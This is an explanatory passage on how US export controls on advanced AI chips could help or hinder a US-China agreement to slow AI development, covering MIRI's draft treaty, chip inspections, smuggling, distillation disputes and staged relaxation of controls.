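The United States tightly restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. These export controls could help an agreement by limiting how many chips reach places where inspectors could not track them, and by giving Washington something to offer. Under MIRI's draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so China could regain access by joining. The United States and China would still both have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country might build factories with it and then leave the agreement.

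The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. The Straits Times reports that Beijing objects to measures that could prevent it from catching up. Suppose China thinks a joint slowdown would leave it permanently behind, and so scores a slowdown at 0.5 instead of 3. It would then prefer an open race, which scores 1, and even perfect verification would not persuade it to slow down. The controls also encourage smuggling and give China a reason to build its own chip industry, both of which would make its chips harder to track later.

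Scher and colleagues admit that the United States, too, would make a concession under their agreement by giving up its lead in AI. VietNamNet quotes Trump as unwilling to share AI advances with China because his country is so far ahead.

According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US and China kept chip controls out of the September hotline talks. This probably made a small agreement easier, but a treaty based on tracking chips would have to address those controls. Distillation is another source of conflict. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it to copy American models, which China denied. Su Lian Jye of the research firm Omdia, quoted in *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), called the new dialogue a good start but doubted that it would settle disputes over distillation or the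 pace of development.

The United States could relax its export controls in stages, allowing China to buy more chips as China admitted more inspectors. The sales would reward cooperation and would end if China refused to admit inspectors. But the United States could not take back chips already sold, so it would need confidence in the inspections before it allowed many sales.
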